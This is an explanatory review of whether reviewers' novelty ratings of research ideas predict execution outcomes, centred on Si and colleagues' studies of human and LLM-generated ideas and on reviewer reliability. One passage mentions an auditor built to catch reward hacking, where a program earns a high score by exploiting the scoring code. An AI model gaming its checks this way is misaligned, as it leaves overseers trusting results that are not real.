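# Do reviewer ratings of novelty predict which research ideas succeed when executed?

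## Novelty ratings, execution and measures of success

Researchers, funding agencies and conference organisers choose among research ideas before anyone knows how the ideas will turn out. Among other things, they judge novelty, which is how far an idea differs from existing work. A novelty rating is a reviewer's score for that difference. Executing an idea means building the method, running the experiments and reporting the results. Whether novelty ratings predict how well an idea turns out when executed is an empirical question, and it has become pressing because ideas are now easy to produce.

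Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a large language model (LLM) write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic. Human experts writing on the same topics spent an average of 5.5 hours on one idea each. Execution took far longer, an average of 103 hours per idea, when Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each for a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. At that rate, executing the 200 distinct ideas on one topic would take a full-time researcher about ten years.

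Software agents can take over much of this labour, but choosing which ideas to test is still necessary. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that as the cost of producing another hypothesis approaches zero, the bottleneck moves to the money and equipment for testing it. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents both propose and implement ideas, but still regards testing every plausible idea as infeasible because implementation and verification are the main expense. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) notes that fluent but empty plans also use up computing time and reviewers' attention.

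Novelty often enters the choice at this point. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It discards any idea too similar to the existing literature before the experiments begin. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found novelty checks in many such systems. Novelty is surely attractive partly because it is convenient to check, since a reviewer can compare an idea with earlier literature as soon as someone proposes it. The idea's value is "only weakly observable" at that stage, in the words of *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), because it depends on experiments nobody has run.

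### Three meanings of novelty

Scholars define novelty in various ways, but according to *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), they agree that it means presenting new information. In practice, the word can refer to a reviewer's opinion, the output of a formula, or who did something first, and a paper can be novel in one of these senses but not another.

The reviewer's opinion is the novelty rating. The 43-project study used a scale from 1 to 10 with wording attached to six of the scores:

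| Score | Label | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not novel at all | Essentially the same as many existing papers |
| 3 | Mostly not novel | Very close to existing work, with minor variations |
| 5 | Somewhat novel | Some differences, but too incremental to justify a paper |
| 6 | Reasonably novel | Notable differences, probably enough for a paper |
| 8 | Clearly novel | Major differences from all known work, and a significant advance |
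| 10 | Very novel | Highly original, groundbreaking or unexpected, and impactful |

Reviewers of the finished projects used this version, while reviewers of the unexecuted proposals had used a similar form with the same range. They could search for related work and had to justify each score in writing. Choosing between a 5 and a 6 means judging whether the idea deserves a paper. The descriptions of the high scores also combine how different an idea is with how valuable it is, so a reviewer who follows the wording for an 8 or a 10 is already partly predicting the idea's success. If high ratings later went with good outcomes, this overlap might explain part of the association.

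The same score can mean different levels of novelty in different studies. On the 1 to 10 scale in *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), a 6 means "incremental", which includes the standard application of a known method to a new domain. In the table above, a 6 means that the idea probably merits a paper. Reviewers for ICML (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rate originality from 1 to 4, and their instructions count new insight into existing methods as original. NeurIPS (2026), another leading machine-learning conference, also does not require a new method for originality. A careful comparison of old techniques could therefore receive a high originality score at either conference and a middling one elsewhere.

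Some studies compute novelty from text or citations instead of asking reviewers to rate it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers from the journal *Nature Communications* and their reviews. They measured the papers' novelty with a method that Brian Uzzi and colleagues devised in 2013, which treats unusual pairings of journals in a paper's reference list as a sign of novelty. *MindFlow* (2026) computes novelty from text. A language model turns each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the novelty score is the idea's distance from existing literature, averaged over its motivation and its method.

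Such formulas are easy to compute and repeat, but a paper can have an unusual reference list without making a discovery. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) combined several distance measures and found that the resulting scores did not fully match peers' judgements. We cannot tell from that mismatch alone whether the scores or the peers were wrong.

Neither kind of score settles whether an idea was in fact the first of its kind, which is a historical question. Liu and Zhai start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. The date also matters, so *IdeaScientist* (2026) includes one novelty score based on all the closest papers and another based only on those published before a cutoff. A search can refute a claim to be first by finding one earlier paper, but it can't quite establish the claim, because it may miss a paper in another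 field that uses a different name for the idea. In the 2024 ideation study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new, but the lack of such links in the other 218 does not show that the ideas they reviewed were new.

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), an LLM compares an idea with a retrieved paper and gives it a "precedence" score from 1 to 5, which then serves as a reward for the system that produces the ideas. A high score could mean that the idea came first or that the search retrieved the wrong paper.

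### Execution and measures of success

Reviewers give an ideation score to an idea before it is executed and an execution score to the finished project. In the 43-project study, researchers had three months to implement an idea, run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They had to keep the proposed method but could change details such as datasets and baselines. Reviewers then scored the projects and also rated how faithful each one was to the original idea.

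Choi and colleagues express the difficulty in notation. Let *x* be an idea, *g* the process that turns it into a working program, and *v* the test that scores the program. The measured value of the idea is then

*f*(*x*) = *v*(*g*(*x*)).

Nobody can observe an idea's worth on its own, because a poor result may come from a bad idea, a clumsy implementation or an unsuitable test. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of economics papers, therefore separates idea quality from execution.

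The most direct measure of success is the gain over a baseline, which is how much better the new method performs than an established one on the same test. On the effectiveness scale of the 43-project study, a 3 means the method is mostly on par with existing baselines, and an 8 means strong and consistent improvement across several datasets or metrics. However, the gain depends on the strength of the baseline and doesn't reflect the importance of the problem. It may also be spurious. The system that Choi and colleagues built includes an auditor that looks for trivial solutions, programs that do the wrong task or implement a different idea, and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring program). Under this measure, every negative result is also a failure, though some are informative enough that NeurIPS has a separate category for them.

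Reviewers' scores of the finished paper usually also cover soundness, meaning whether the method and experiments can test what the idea claims. ICML instructs reviewers to rate soundness separately from impact, since a modest paper can be rigorous. But these scores are still judgements. The reviewers can see the results, but they belong to the same community as the people who scored the ideas and probably share its tastes. A shared bias could therefore make the two sets of scores agree regardless of how well the ideas worked. Testing novelty ratings against an overall score that rewards novelty is also partly circular.

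Publication is easier to count but harder to interpret. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough to be accepted. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on the limitations of deep learning, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the idea worked. But many negative results never reach a journal, and a publication count misses whatever others might have learned from them.

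Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, note that citation counts also vary with the number of co-authors, the prestige of the journal and whether the results are positive. They cite an argument that exaggerated or invalid findings often attract more citations. Citations also take years to accumulate. Liu and Zhai object that citations mix novelty with impact.

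Replication, in which another team repeats the work and gets the same result, is a better guide to whether a finding is true, but it doesn't show whether the finding matters, and it can't be used to judge projects that no one repeats. Later adoption, in products, patents or other people's methods, comes closest to what funders say they want, but it takes a long time and its causes are hard to identify. According to research that Gallo and Glisson cite, only about 10% of grants from the US National Institutes of Health over three decades led directly to a patent, while bringing five patented therapies to market drew on more than 100,000 papers, so no one knows how much any one idea contributed to a therapy.

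Whether reviews predict success can depend on how success is measured. Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies that compared funding decisions or review scores with external measures of research quality. Of these studies, 69% used publications or citations, and only 25% used more than one measure. Some of the studies with more than one measure found that funding decisions predicted success much better on one measure than on another.

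### Correlation, reliability and predictive validity

Most of the evidence comes in the form of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Suppose that two reviewers rate five ideas for novelty, and that a team then executes all five and records the gain over a baseline in percentage points:

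| Idea | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Gain after execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 5 |

To correlate two columns, we subtract the column average from each score, multiply the two differences for each idea, and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. The correlation between the two reviewers' scores is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. This measures reliability, which is how far independent or repeated ratings of the same thing agree. The correlation between Reviewer 1's scores and the gains is 3/√(10 × 10) = 0.3, and Reviewer 2's scores happen to give the same result. This measures predictive validity, which is how well an earlier score predicts a later outcome.

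The reviewers in this example agree with each other far more than either agrees with the results. Both gave a low rating to idea A, which did second best, and a high rating to idea D, which did second worst. High reliability doesn't prove validity, since two people can make the same mistake, but low reliability does limit it, because a score that is mostly noise can't predict much. A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line prediction from the ratings would account for only 9% of the variation in gains (0.3 squared). With only five ideas, a correlation of that size could easily be luck, and even with 43, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 before a conventional test can distinguish it from zero.

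### What a novelty rating might predict

People who ask whether novelty predicts success may be asking different questions. One is whether ideas rated more novel do better on average, which an ordinary correlation between ratings and outcomes measures. This question is the natural one for anyone who has to accept all the results, good and bad.

Novelty ratings could predict rare large successes even if they don't predict higher average gains. Suppose ten ideas have high novelty ratings, and nine of them gain nothing while one gains 20 points. Another ten ideas have low ratings and gain 3 points each. The high-rated group averages 2 points and the low-rated group 3, so the correlation between rating and gain is slightly negative, but the best idea is in the high-rated group. Somebody who can test many ideas and keep only the best should prefer that group, and automated research often works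 this way. For example, the stated aim of Choi and colleagues is to maximise the best *f*(*x*) among the ideas tested within a fixed budget. Testing whether real novel ideas follow this pattern requires data on extreme results, which small studies seldom have.

Finally, a novelty rating may predict whether other people will later call the work novel. This is closer to reliability than to success, since it compares two judgements of novelty, though the second group of reviewers has seen the results. The 43-project study correlated each ideation score only with the score for the same quality after execution, such as novelty with novelty and effectiveness with effectiveness. Its correlations for novelty were close to zero. They are evidence about whether the first reviewers' judgements of novelty held up after execution, but they don't show whether the ideas those reviewers rated as novel worked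 any better than the rest.

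## How reviewers form a novelty score and how far they agree

Reviewers judge an idea's novelty against the earlier work they happen to know, so they might lower their score after reading a similar paper. In the 2024 ideation study by Si and colleagues, one reviewer praised an idea as "one that I have not heard of before". Another considered a combination of two well-studied techniques reasonably novel as long as nobody had already published it, and said they knew of no such paper.

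Reviewers who know the same literature can still disagree about an idea's novelty, because they may compare different parts of the idea with that literature. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), which tested an automated system for assessing novelty against human reviewers, describes a submission that half the reviewers judged mainly by its method and half by its application. The two groups reached opposite conclusions. Some reviewers also gave only a broad verdict while others examined technical details, so they could agree on the facts and still disagree about the novelty.

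### The 2024 ideation study

Si and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce research ideas that experts would consider as novel as those of other experts. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one idea each, and 79 to review the ideas. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Each writer received $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas received a further $1,000. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. Such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could execute them later.

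For each topic a writer chose, the team took an idea on the same topic from a system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system searched for related papers, generated ideas, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three sources: the human writers, the top of the system's ranking, and a selection that the study's first author made by hand from the system's output. The last two groups shared only 17 ideas, so the first author's judgment of which ideas were best differed considerably from the automated ranking.

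The team also tried to stop writing style from influencing the scores. Everyone followed the same template, a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and machine ideas apart were right only half the time. Each idea went to between two and four reviewers, who didn't know its source and spent an average of 32 minutes on a review. Their 298 reviews produced these average scores, all on scales from 1 to 10:

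| Quality | Human ideas | LLM ideas, ranked by the system | LLM ideas, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The per-reviewer test compares scores given by the same person, which removes the effect of some reviewers being more generous than others. On average, the 70 reviewers in that test scored the system's top-ranked ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty than the human ideas. They scored the system's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

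A gap of 0.8 points is less than half the standard deviation of the scores, so many human ideas scored above many of the model's. But the gap falls around the point on the scale where an idea begins to merit a paper. However, the study compares a language model's selected ideas with fairly typical ideas from researchers, not their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

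Vagueness may also raise a novelty score, because a loosely described method is hard to match to an existing paper. In their written comments, reviewers often complained that the machine's ideas were vague about implementation. They found the human ideas more grounded in existing research but less innovative. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

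### What the reviewers rewarded

That comment describes a trade-off between novelty and the prospect of success, and the correlations between scores show how reviewers handled it:

| | Correlation with overall score | Correlation with novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.854 | 0.719 |
| Novelty | 0.725 | – |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.642 | 0.357 |
| Feasibility | 0.097 | −0.073 |

Reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they found exciting and novel, but feasibility made almost no difference, even though feasibility scores varied about as much as novelty scores. Perhaps reviewers thought that any prompting project was feasible enough, or that practical difficulties were for whoever carried out the project to solve. They did care whether an idea would work once built, since overall scores had a correlation of 0.642 with expected effectiveness.

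Ratings of novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated, so a high novelty rating did not indicate whether an idea would be hard or easy to execute. Novelty correlated more strongly with expected effectiveness (0.357), meaning that reviewers who called an idea novel also tended to predict that it would perform well. The 43-project study tests whether they were right.

Excitement accounts for much of the link between novelty and the overall score. From the three correlations among these scores, we can calculate that the correlation between novelty and the overall score falls from 0.725 to about 0.31 when excitement is held constant. With novelty held constant, the correlation between excitement and the overall score is about 0.70. Reviewers seem to have mostly rewarded ideas that would be exciting if they worked, and gave less weight to novelty on its own.

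We can't tell from the correlations which judgement came first. A reviewer may become excited because an idea is new, or may feel excited and then score the idea generously for novelty. The same reviewer gave all five scores in one sitting, so a general liking for an idea could also have raised most of them.

### Resemblance to the reviewer's own ideas

Reviewers also draw on their own research when making the comparison. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses on the topics of their own papers. A language model extracted the research question and relevant background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The team discarded any extract that revealed the paper's hypothesis, and 26 language models then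 proposed answers to the remaining questions.

Each author received five of these hypotheses and had to pass a short test on the rating criteria. They then scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

Authors rated a hypothesis as less novel and more probable the more it resembled their own. The team measured resemblance by comparing embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. An increase of 0.1 in resemblance was associated with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower and a probability rating about 0.3 points higher.

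This may not be bias, because the authors had already studied their own hypothesis and often had evidence for it. A similar one really was less new to them and more likely to be true. A reviewer from another field who had never considered the hypothesis might have found it more novel and less plausible. An idea's novelty score could therefore depend on whether the organisers send it to specialists in its topic or to people whose work is less related.

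Probability mattered more than novelty to the scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty and about the same for feasibility. The scientists were also more willing to adopt a hypothesis that resembled their own idea, even after controlling for all three ratings. Scientists in biology and medicine gave probability more weight than social scientists did, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in those fields.

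In the ideation study, by contrast, novelty was closely tied to the overall score. This may be because a reviewer giving an overall score is judging someone else's proposal and loses nothing if an exciting idea fails. The chance of success matters more when scientists rate their willingness to adopt an idea, since they would be spending their own time on it. The two studies also differ in field and statistical method, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it gives funders a reason to ask reviewers whether they would pursue an idea themselves, as well as how good they think it is.

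### The wording of a proposal

The ideation study put every idea into one style, but grant applicants choose their own words. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 3,210 applications to two US government funders. About one word in a hundred was promotional. In the foundation's data, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most, after allowing for factors such as the applicant's publications and earlier grants.

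Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, found much the same in 11,535 biomedical applications. Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with odds of funding about 1.5 times as high, but a full percentage point would double the typical amount. Funded applications to the foundation averaged 1.02% promotional words and unfunded ones 0.98%, a difference of about one word in an application of average length. The two studies share authors and draw on the same foundation's applications, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first.

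Neither result concerns novelty ratings directly, but Peng and colleagues also measured the novelty of the foundation's applications by how unusual their combinations of references were. Applications with more promotional words scored higher on this measure. The measure had no significant association with funding, which was more closely associated with promotional language.

The promotional words may not have persuaded anyone, since applicants with stronger projects may simply write with more confidence. However, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral ones in a computer experiment and concluded that the promotional versions may make a more positive impression. A better test would give reviewers the same proposal in plain and promotional versions and compare their novelty ratings.

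### How far reviewers agree

Si and colleagues tested agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how well the other half's scores separated them. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of about 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time. Those reviewers could see experimental results, which probably made their task easier.

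Reviewers also agreed poorly on novelty in particular. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed the novelty ratings of 98 ideas from the study and found that two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement, because most scores lie near the middle of the scale. If reviewers drew their scores at random from a bell curve with the same spread, about 16% of pairs would match and about 45% would come within a point.

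Reviewers also show low agreement when they judge completed research. Bao and colleagues collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and compared papers in pairs. When one reviewer scored the first paper higher than another reviewer scored the second, a separate pair of reviewers ranked the two papers the same way 61% of the time. This figure is for overall scores, and differences in reviewers' generosity probably lowered it, since different people reviewed the two papers. If the scores follow a bell curve, 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers of the same paper.

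The most pessimistic result comes from grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. Two reviewers could therefore find the same number of faults in an application and give it different scores.

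All of the applications in Pier and colleagues' study had eventually won funding, which makes agreement harder to detect. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of one reviewer's overall score was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method of estimation. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimates fell, in several cases to zero. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers can't reliably rank strong applications, but weak evidence that they can't tell strong applications from poor ones.

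*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for top-scoring ones. People deciding which ideas to execute usually have to choose among the top-scoring ones.

Judgements of novelty appear to be at least as unreliable as judgements of overall merit. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals. Reviewers were particularly unreliable on significance and on innovation, the criterion closest to novelty. They agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and grants are easy to count. All the proposals eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so the low reliability may partly reflect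 their narrow range of quality.

Reviewers with more expertise would not necessarily agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that specialists disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complicated applications.

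### Perceived and computed novelty

Before a formula can replace reviewers, who disagree widely about novelty, someone has to show that it measures novelty. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) notes that comparing formulas with experts' judgements on a large scale is expensive. Researchers often check a new formula against an older one, or against citations, instead. A new formula can agree with an older one because it repeats the same mistakes.

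Existing direct comparisons give mixed results, even for the same type of score. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared two scores based on reference lists with tags that experts at F1000Prime, a service for recommending papers, had attached to published work. One score, built on the Uzzi method, mostly agreed with the tags, and the other did not. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* later tested a score of the Uzzi type against experts' tags and got less favourable results, though its own text-based measure did better.

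The reviewer ratings used in this comparison are also hard to separate from overall judgments of the papers. Liu and Zhai selected conference papers on which reviewers agreed that novelty was high or low. High novelty coincided with acceptance, and low novelty with rejection, in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. Good papers may be more novel, or reviewers may give low novelty scores to papers they already want to reject. In either case, a formula that detected only general quality would appear to measure novelty very well on data like these.

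Automated measures of novelty do poorly on fresh ideas. Bao and colleagues tested formulas based on features such as word overlap and embedding distance, and found them little better than chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. They also asked three language models to rate the hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality, and most of the models' ratings were slightly above the middle of the scale. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the hypothesis rated as more novel in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science.

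The untrained judges in that study are now old, but two strong newer models often disagreed about what was new, even with a search engine and only three categories. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched the literature and labelled proposed experiments as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

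### What averaging can repair

If reviewers make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them out. Suppose that one reviewer's rating has reliability *r*. The average of *k* independent ratings then has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several ratings from *r*, the reliability of a single rating. If *r* is 0.2, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.43, and it takes 12 ratings to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues found values of *r* between 0.18 and 0.29 at the four Norwegian funders. At those values, it would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Forscher and colleagues estimated that it would take 12 reviewers per proposal for the overall scores of NIH proposals to reach a reliability of 0.5.

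Few institutions have enough reviewer time to use a large panel for every idea. At 32 minutes per review, 12 reviews of one proposal in the ideation study would have taken 6.4 hours, which is longer than the average writer spent on the idea but far less than the 103 hours that execution took. A sensible compromise might be to use two or three reviewers to discard weak ideas and larger panels for those that remain.

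Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most disagreement depends on the particular application. Discussion can bring the members of a panel into agreement without making another panel more likely to reach the same verdict. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement of 0.084 between individual reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.665, but agreement between panels was −0.052, slightly below chance.

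Averaging reviewers' scores can't remove errors they share. If they all tend to call exciting ideas novel, or are all impressed by the same confident wording, a larger panel will make the average more precise but leave the shared error in it. Averaging also can't resolve differences over what novelty means. If half the reviewers judge the method and half the application, the average may not describe the novelty of either.

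Sometimes the average is worse than the best single review. Suppose three reviewers give an idea an 8 for novelty, and a fourth gives it a 2 and links to a paper that already contains the idea. The average is 6.5, which on the ideation study's scale is novel enough for a paper. But the fourth reviewer has shown that the idea is not new.

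## What happened when 43 rated ideas were carried out

Si and colleagues had 43 ideas from their ideation study executed, 19 written by human researchers and 24 generated by the system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had scored all 43 before they were executed, so the team could compare those scores with what reviewers later thought of the results. Si and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

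### Assignment, execution and review

Executors told the team which of the seven topics they preferred, and the team gave each of them a random idea on a topic they preferred, without saying whether a person or a model had written it. If executors had chosen their own ideas, the most skilled might have taken the most attractive ones, which would have partly skewed the results. Each executor earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and could keep and publish the project.

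Sixty-six people started projects and 43 finished them. Of the 23 who did not, 22 left for personal reasons. The other had received an idea so vague that executing it would have meant inventing the method, and the team ended that project.

Executors had to list every change they wanted to make, and the team checked that none of them altered the proposed method. The human ideas needed an average of 2.9 types of change and the AI ideas 3.1. Most changes concerned datasets, models, metrics or the exact wording of prompts. For example, one executor removed a dataset from an AI idea because the dataset did not exist. Reviewers later rated faithfulness to the original idea at an average of 6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas, where a 6 means that the core idea is intact but some details have changed notably.

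Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. They read the paper and the code without knowing the source of the idea, and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review. Their form was similar to the ideation study's, but it added a score for soundness, and they now rated effectiveness on measured results instead of a forecast.

### Scores before and after execution

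These are the average scores when each idea counts once:

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score. A 5 for effectiveness means mixed results with very small gains, so the average project from either group fell short of a consistent improvement.

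The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every quality. However, when each idea counts once, the final scores of the two groups don't differ significantly on any quality. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But four reviews of the same project all depend on that project's results, so they aren't independent, and the test that counts each idea once is more trustworthy. The AI ideas lost their lead, but there isn't enough evidence in the study to conclude that they were worse than the human ideas.

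After execution, the AI ideas' novelty scores fell 1.04 points more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas' lead before execution accounts for 0.87 of that difference, and the human ideas' lead afterwards accounts for the other 0.17. For effectiveness, the difference was 1.83 points, with 1.17 from the AI ideas' earlier lead and 0.66 from the human ideas' later one.

Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea's scores before and after execution controls for differences in quality between ideas, which makes the test more sensitive. This works if the earlier scores predict the later ones. Otherwise, subtracting one from the other combines the noise in both. The comparison still produced significant results because the AI ideas had started with much higher scores.

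The stable average scores of the human ideas are not enough to show that reviewers judged those ideas well, because an average can stay the same while some scores rise and others fall. A reviewer choosing among ideas needs to know how each one will do.

### Correlations between the two sets of scores

An appendix to the study reports how closely the ideation scores matched the execution scores within each group. The table below adds approximate 95% intervals, which show the range of true correlations that would be compatible with each result:

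| Quality | AI ideas (24) | Interval | Human ideas (19) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.019 | −0.42 to 0.39 | −0.084 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.321 | −0.64 to 0.09 | 0.205 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Effectiveness | 0.172 | −0.25 to 0.54 | 0.022 | −0.44 to 0.47 |
| Overall | −0.092 | −0.48 to 0.32 | 0.158 | −0.32 to 0.57 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation. It converts a correlation *r* from *n* ideas into

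*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts the two ends back into correlations. For the novelty of the 24 AI ideas, *z* is −0.019 and the margin is 1.96/√21 = 0.428. The range for *z* is therefore −0.447 to 0.409, which corresponds to correlations from −0.42 to 0.39.

Both novelty correlations are close to zero, but neither group is large enough to rule out a moderate link. Pooling the two gives about −0.05, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.27, so a strong link between novelty scores before and after execution is unlikely, at least for scores this noisy.

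The forecasts of effectiveness did little better. For human ideas the correlation is 0.022, even though their average score hardly changed, so reviewers were about right on average but could barely predict which ideas would work. The strongest correlation in the table, −0.321, is weak evidence that the AI ideas that most excited reviewers tended to disappoint. Its interval includes zero, the matching correlation for human ideas is positive, and one of eight correlations could easily be this strong by chance.

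Each of these figures relates a quality's rating before execution to the same quality's rating afterward, so none of them answers the main question. The appendix doesn't include the correlation between novelty before execution and effectiveness after it. It would also show whether the first reviewers were right to expect more of the ideas they rated as novel. The team released its data, so other researchers could calculate this correlation.

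Two other results are indirect evidence on the question. The first is that the AI ideas, which reviewers had rated 0.87 points higher for novelty than the other group's, then scored 0.66 points lower for effectiveness. Choosing the AI ideas for their novelty would not have led to more effective ideas in this sample. However, this is a single comparison between groups that differ in much besides novelty, and the difference in effectiveness could be due to chance.

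The second is a correlation of 0.291 between novelty and effectiveness scores after execution. This is weak evidence that novel ideas worked better, because the same reviewers gave both scores after seeing the results. A good result may have made a method seem more original, or a generous reviewer may have raised both scores. Ideas whose effectiveness scores fell more after execution also tended to fall more in novelty (a correlation of 0.434), even though the executors had kept the methods the same. Novelty scores given after the experiments are therefore a poor substitute for scores given before them.

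### Eight ideas with both scores

Si and colleagues also printed the full scores of eight randomly selected ideas, which makes it possible to compare novelty before execution with effectiveness after it:

| Idea | Source | Novelty, before | Feasibility, before | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge | Human | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
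| Adaptive Semantic Masking | AI | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Adaptive Contextual Pruning | AI | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Conceptual Pivot Prompting | AI | 6.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Self-improving Memory | Human | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Differential Confidence Mapping | AI | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Compound LLM System | Human | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
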